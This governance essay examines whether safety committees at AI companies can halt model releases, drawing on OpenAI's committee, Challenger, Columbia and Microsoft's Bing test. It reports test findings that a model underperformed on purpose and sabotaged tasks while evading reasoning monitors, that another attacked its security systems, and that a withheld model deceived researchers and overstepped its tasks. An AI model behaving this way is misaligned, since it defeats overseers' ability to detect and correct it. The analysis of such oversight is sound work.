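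The evidence about Astra was mostly encouraging. When testers tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. When researchers instructed it to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

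A cautious reviewer could have asked for more time after seeing these results, so it matters who made the decision. OpenAI uses "we" in both documents and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. If the SSC's approval right works as OpenAI promised, the committee must have approved the release or at least let it go ahead. Neither document records whether any member had doubts, or whether the committee required anything management had not already planned.

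OpenAI has also added what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use, so a model that fails should not reach the company's own staff. This covers the gap Akash noticed in the 2023 policy better than any of the SSC's published powers do. Its strength depends on who sets the pass mark and who can waive the result, and OpenAI does not explain either in the overview.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

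In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and evaluated advanced models for the US government. He is well placed to notice when a test does not support management's conclusion.

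Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, but this makes him more independent of the company. It also appears to meet OpenAI's commitment to Delaware that at least two of the Foundation's directors would stay off the company's board. If the other members of the SSC remained, three of its five members were still directors of both the Foundation and the company.

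Christiano kept his post as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, but he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is a sensible precaution, since he would otherwise be helping the government assess a company he oversees, or its competitors. However, the government loses an experienced evaluator for that work, and OpenAI gets his help only for the hours he can spare from another job.

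### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI said that it had chosen not to release the model (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) and confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

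OpenAI deserves credit for this, especially because it had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But if management made the choice itself, it is hardly evidence that the SSC could have forced it. A binding veto makes a difference only when management wants to release a model and the committee refuses.

The SSC can also affect releases without acting, because management may withhold a model that it expects the committee to refuse. An outsider may learn little about the committee from seeing a model withheld. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company with a powerless committee would withhold one model in twelve, and a company with an effective committee one in ten. One withheld model would then raise the odds that the committee is effective by a factor of only 1.2.

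The model's faults also make this an easy case. Customers do not want an assistant that ignores instructions and deceives them, so commercial and safety reasons supported the same decision. A harder case would be a model that customers love and that behaves well in nearly every test, but that a few specialists believe could help someone cause a catastrophe.

How much the decision achieved depends on what OpenAI does with later models. To judge whether the company has kept to its standard, an outsider would need to know which of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults OpenAI fixed before releasing a successor, how it tested the fixes, and whether the SSC saw the results. If management just decides that the same behaviour is acceptable, the September decision will only have postponed the release of a model with those faults.

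## When objections and formal powers came under pressure

There is no public record of Anthropic's RSO or OpenAI's SSC refusing a release that the chief executive was determined to make. The best evidence of how such a refusal might go comes from other disputes, the oldest of which was over a space shuttle.

### Challenger

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz claimed that his system of vetoes would have prevented the launch of Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. This is less clear because the night before the launch, managers at the company that employed the worried engineers gave up what was effectively a veto.

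Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets, which used rubber O-rings to seal the joints between segments. Hot gas escaping through a joint could destroy the shuttle. On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that cold rubber would move too slowly to seal the joints.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the teleconference held before the launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, soot had leaked past the first seal. The evidence was weak, because a flight at 75°F had also leaked, though less, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. Lawrence Mulloy, who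 managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then called for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

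Whether a veto would have helped depends on who at Thiokol held it. Boisjoly or Thompson would probably have used one. But a company would be more likely to give it to its head of engineering, and Lund, who held that job, had opposed the launch before he changed his mind. He later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, whereas that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the seals would fail, and a veto is of little use in such an uncertain case if its holder has to prove the danger.

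NASA also had a formal halt. After an O-ring problem in 1985, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which should have stopped flights until someone resolved the problem. But Mulloy was also responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, and he had the power to waive the constraint. He did so six times in a row. The senior officials who approved the Challenger launch had never heard of the constraint or the waivers.

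A veto for NASA's safety staff would probably not have stopped the Challenger launch, because nobody invited them to the teleconference held the night before. The Presidential Commission found that the head of quality assurance at Marshall, the NASA center in charge of the boosters, reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. At headquarters, one member of the chief engineer's staff spent 25% of his time on safety and quality assurance for the shuttle, and another spent 10%.

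The engineers might have stopped the launch as advisers, without a veto, if NASA had required its managers to pass every serious objection to the top, even one that the managers considered resolved. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection, and the launch director said that they would not have launched if they had. That is easy to say after a disaster, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if they had known.

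### NASA's technical authority

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify before each launch that the shuttle was ready. Only this authority could grant waivers, so Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint under such a system. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

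The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle managers paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check them. These staff could either approve the managers' analyses or try to win an argument in a meeting where the other side "almost always has more information". The Board preferred the Air Force's arrangement, in which the independent Aerospace Corporation verified launches. Air Force rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, though the two groups of launches probably differed in other ways too.

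NASA adopted the idea and then diluted it. By April 2005 its officials said they had designated an independently funded authority, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005). The task group reviewing NASA's return to flight thought the agency had met the intent of the investigators' recommendations on management, according to its assessment, published by SpaceRef. But after the first shuttle flight since the accident, a new administrator and the chief engineer moved the authority back into the existing engineering organisations.

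Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, declined to endorse the launch of Discovery in July 2006 because foam might come off parts of the fuel tank called ice-frost ramps. Spaceflight Now reported that it would be the first shuttle flight with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway.

The two officials could vote against the launch but could not block it. Even so, the process was far better than the one in 1986. O'Connor said he voted "no go" partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. NASA published the documents recording the dissent. In a joint statement (NASA, 2006), the two officials said they would have redesigned the ramps first but believed the crew could return safely. Discovery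 did return safely, but this is only weak evidence that Griffin was right, since most risky flights succeed.

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before either company released them. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said that the board found out after reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

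Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but corrected itself after the article appeared. It said Bing had run small tests that mixed its ordinary results with those of an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft has therefore confirmed the main allegation, but the claim that the board then failed to act rests on Kokotajlo's account, and he said he had heard about the episode from others.

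OpenAI's directors also learned of the missed review by chance. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Sam Altman had not brought it up. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

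The safety board's approval was already compulsory, so a binding veto would not have changed this case. The requirement failed because Microsoft could run the model without asking. The test's small size may have contributed, since an engineer can easily regard a limited experiment as something less than a release. A company can avoid this by defining the smallest test that needs approval and by having its software block users' access to a model until the reviewer has signed. This would prevent accidental omissions, though an engineer could still bypass the control deliberately.

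### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Their power to remove him was stronger than any veto over a model, and they had no duty to maximise investors' profits.

The OpenAI board's decision to remove Sam Altman lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had committed around $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter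 and said he regretted his part in it. Altman came back, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

The episode may show that a safety body's legal powers are worthless once staff and investors oppose it, or only that this board used its powers badly. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but in haste, without warning major stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

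WilmerHale also concluded that the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Both accounts can be true, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells them about safety. But the board was not trying to stop any particular model, and it gave employees almost no evidence to judge its decision by.

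Both readings seem partly right. Better preparation might have won over some staff, but even a careful board would have struggled to remove a popular chief executive just before a share sale. A veto over releases would not have helped the directors, because they had no release to block. But a veto might be easier to defend than a dismissal. A six-week delay doesn't force employees to choose between the board and their leader, and it costs investors much less, though a year-long halt could bring back the same pressure.

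### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the next case, the people under pressure had no formal power. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). A week later the three published a letter denying this. They addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

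The two sides disagree about why the researchers were dismissed, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the researchers had committed a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes the three were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

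OpenAI has not described the violations in enough detail for an outsider to judge who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, including people who work on safety, but it could also enforce a vague rule more strictly against employees it finds inconvenient. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing to speak freely. This could happen even if OpenAI was right, because the remaining staff would not know exactly what the rules prohibited.

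A veto would not have protected the three researchers unless it came with protection from dismissal. Anthropic's policy does not give its RSO that protection either. If management alone investigates a charge of mishandling information, it can easily use the charge to remove an official who refuses a release.

### Which remedies would have worked

The October dismissals suggest that the board should control the removal of senior safety researchers as well as the official who holds the veto, because that official depends on people willing to report bad news. The board, or a committee like the SSC, could read the confidential evidence and hear both sides. The company could suspend the person's access in the meantime, so a real leaker could do no further harm.

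Lund did not testify that he feared for his job, so job security would not necessarily have saved Challenger. A rule that uncertainty means no launch would have helped him more, together with a requirement that the launch director receive the objections in the engineers' own words.

The Indian test is a reason to give reviewers direct access to evidence. A reviewer who can see which models are running, and who is using them, doesn't have to wait for a manager to report a new test. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, including Balesni, proposed something similar for models that companies use internally. A dedicated board would oversee decisions about internal use, and a team would enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review.

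Legal backing would make a halt harder to ignore, but so far the law provides little. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but none requires a company to give anyone inside it the power to stop training or a release. California also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, but this protection does not extend to reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR.

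A law requiring the safety board's approval before release would have given Microsoft a stronger reason to ask for that approval. The events of November 2023 show the limits of this remedy, since OpenAI's directors were already legally entitled to act as they did, but no court could have made the employees stay.

### Internal audit

Companies in other industries often rely on internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should have one too. It could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do the work.

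In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that an internal audit team could examine the models themselves, the security and monitoring around them, or the company's governance, including its release gates and controls on overrides. They expect governance audits to be the cheapest and to stay valid longest, because models change faster than reporting lines. Auditors would need access to logs, code and staff as well as policies to get the best evidence.

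Audits seem a good way to find out whether a veto works, but a poor substitute for one, because auditors can't block a decision and usually arrive too late for an urgent one. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company with annual audits could release three between audits. An auditor would not have been on the late-night call with Thiokol, but a competent one could have found the six waivers in the preceding months. A competent auditor could also have noticed that Microsoft was able to launch a test without the safety board's approval. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks AI companies' governance in this way.

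### Should anyone be able to override a halt?

A safety official might wrongly block a model that would have helped defenders fix security flaws, or hold back a good product for months because of a faulty test. An official whom nobody can overrule also has a great deal of power without much accountability. The official may have an incentive to be too cautious, since people will blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits lost to a delay. These are good reasons to keep some kind of override.

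It is hard to tell from a track record whether an official is too cautious. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-month delay costs $2 billion and might prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the delay would remove the danger, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. An official who halted models at exactly that level of risk would be acting reasonably, yet 499 out of every 500 halts would turn out to have been unnecessary. After a dozen halts, a chief executive would probably conclude that the official was useless. An official who really was useless could have the same record, so whoever reviews a halt has to understand the technical argument and not just count false alarms.

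This supports giving the override to the board alone and requiring a record of its use. The halt would stay in force until the directors had heard the official in person and voted, with the chief executive abstaining. They would write down their reasons next to the official's objection and send both to a regulator, or publish them with any dangerous details removed. NASA did roughly this in 2006, except that the override belonged to the administrator, who also ran the agency. Each override should cover only one decision, so that a board waiving the same halt six times would have to give its reasons each time.

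The main weakness of this arrangement is the board. Directors who depend on management for their information, or who fear losing the staff, as OpenAI's board did, may approve every override the chief executive requests. An urgent danger might also leave them little time to understand the evidence. With a written record, they would have to put their names to the decision, and a regulator or a court could later see what the safety official had told them, but they could still approve the override.
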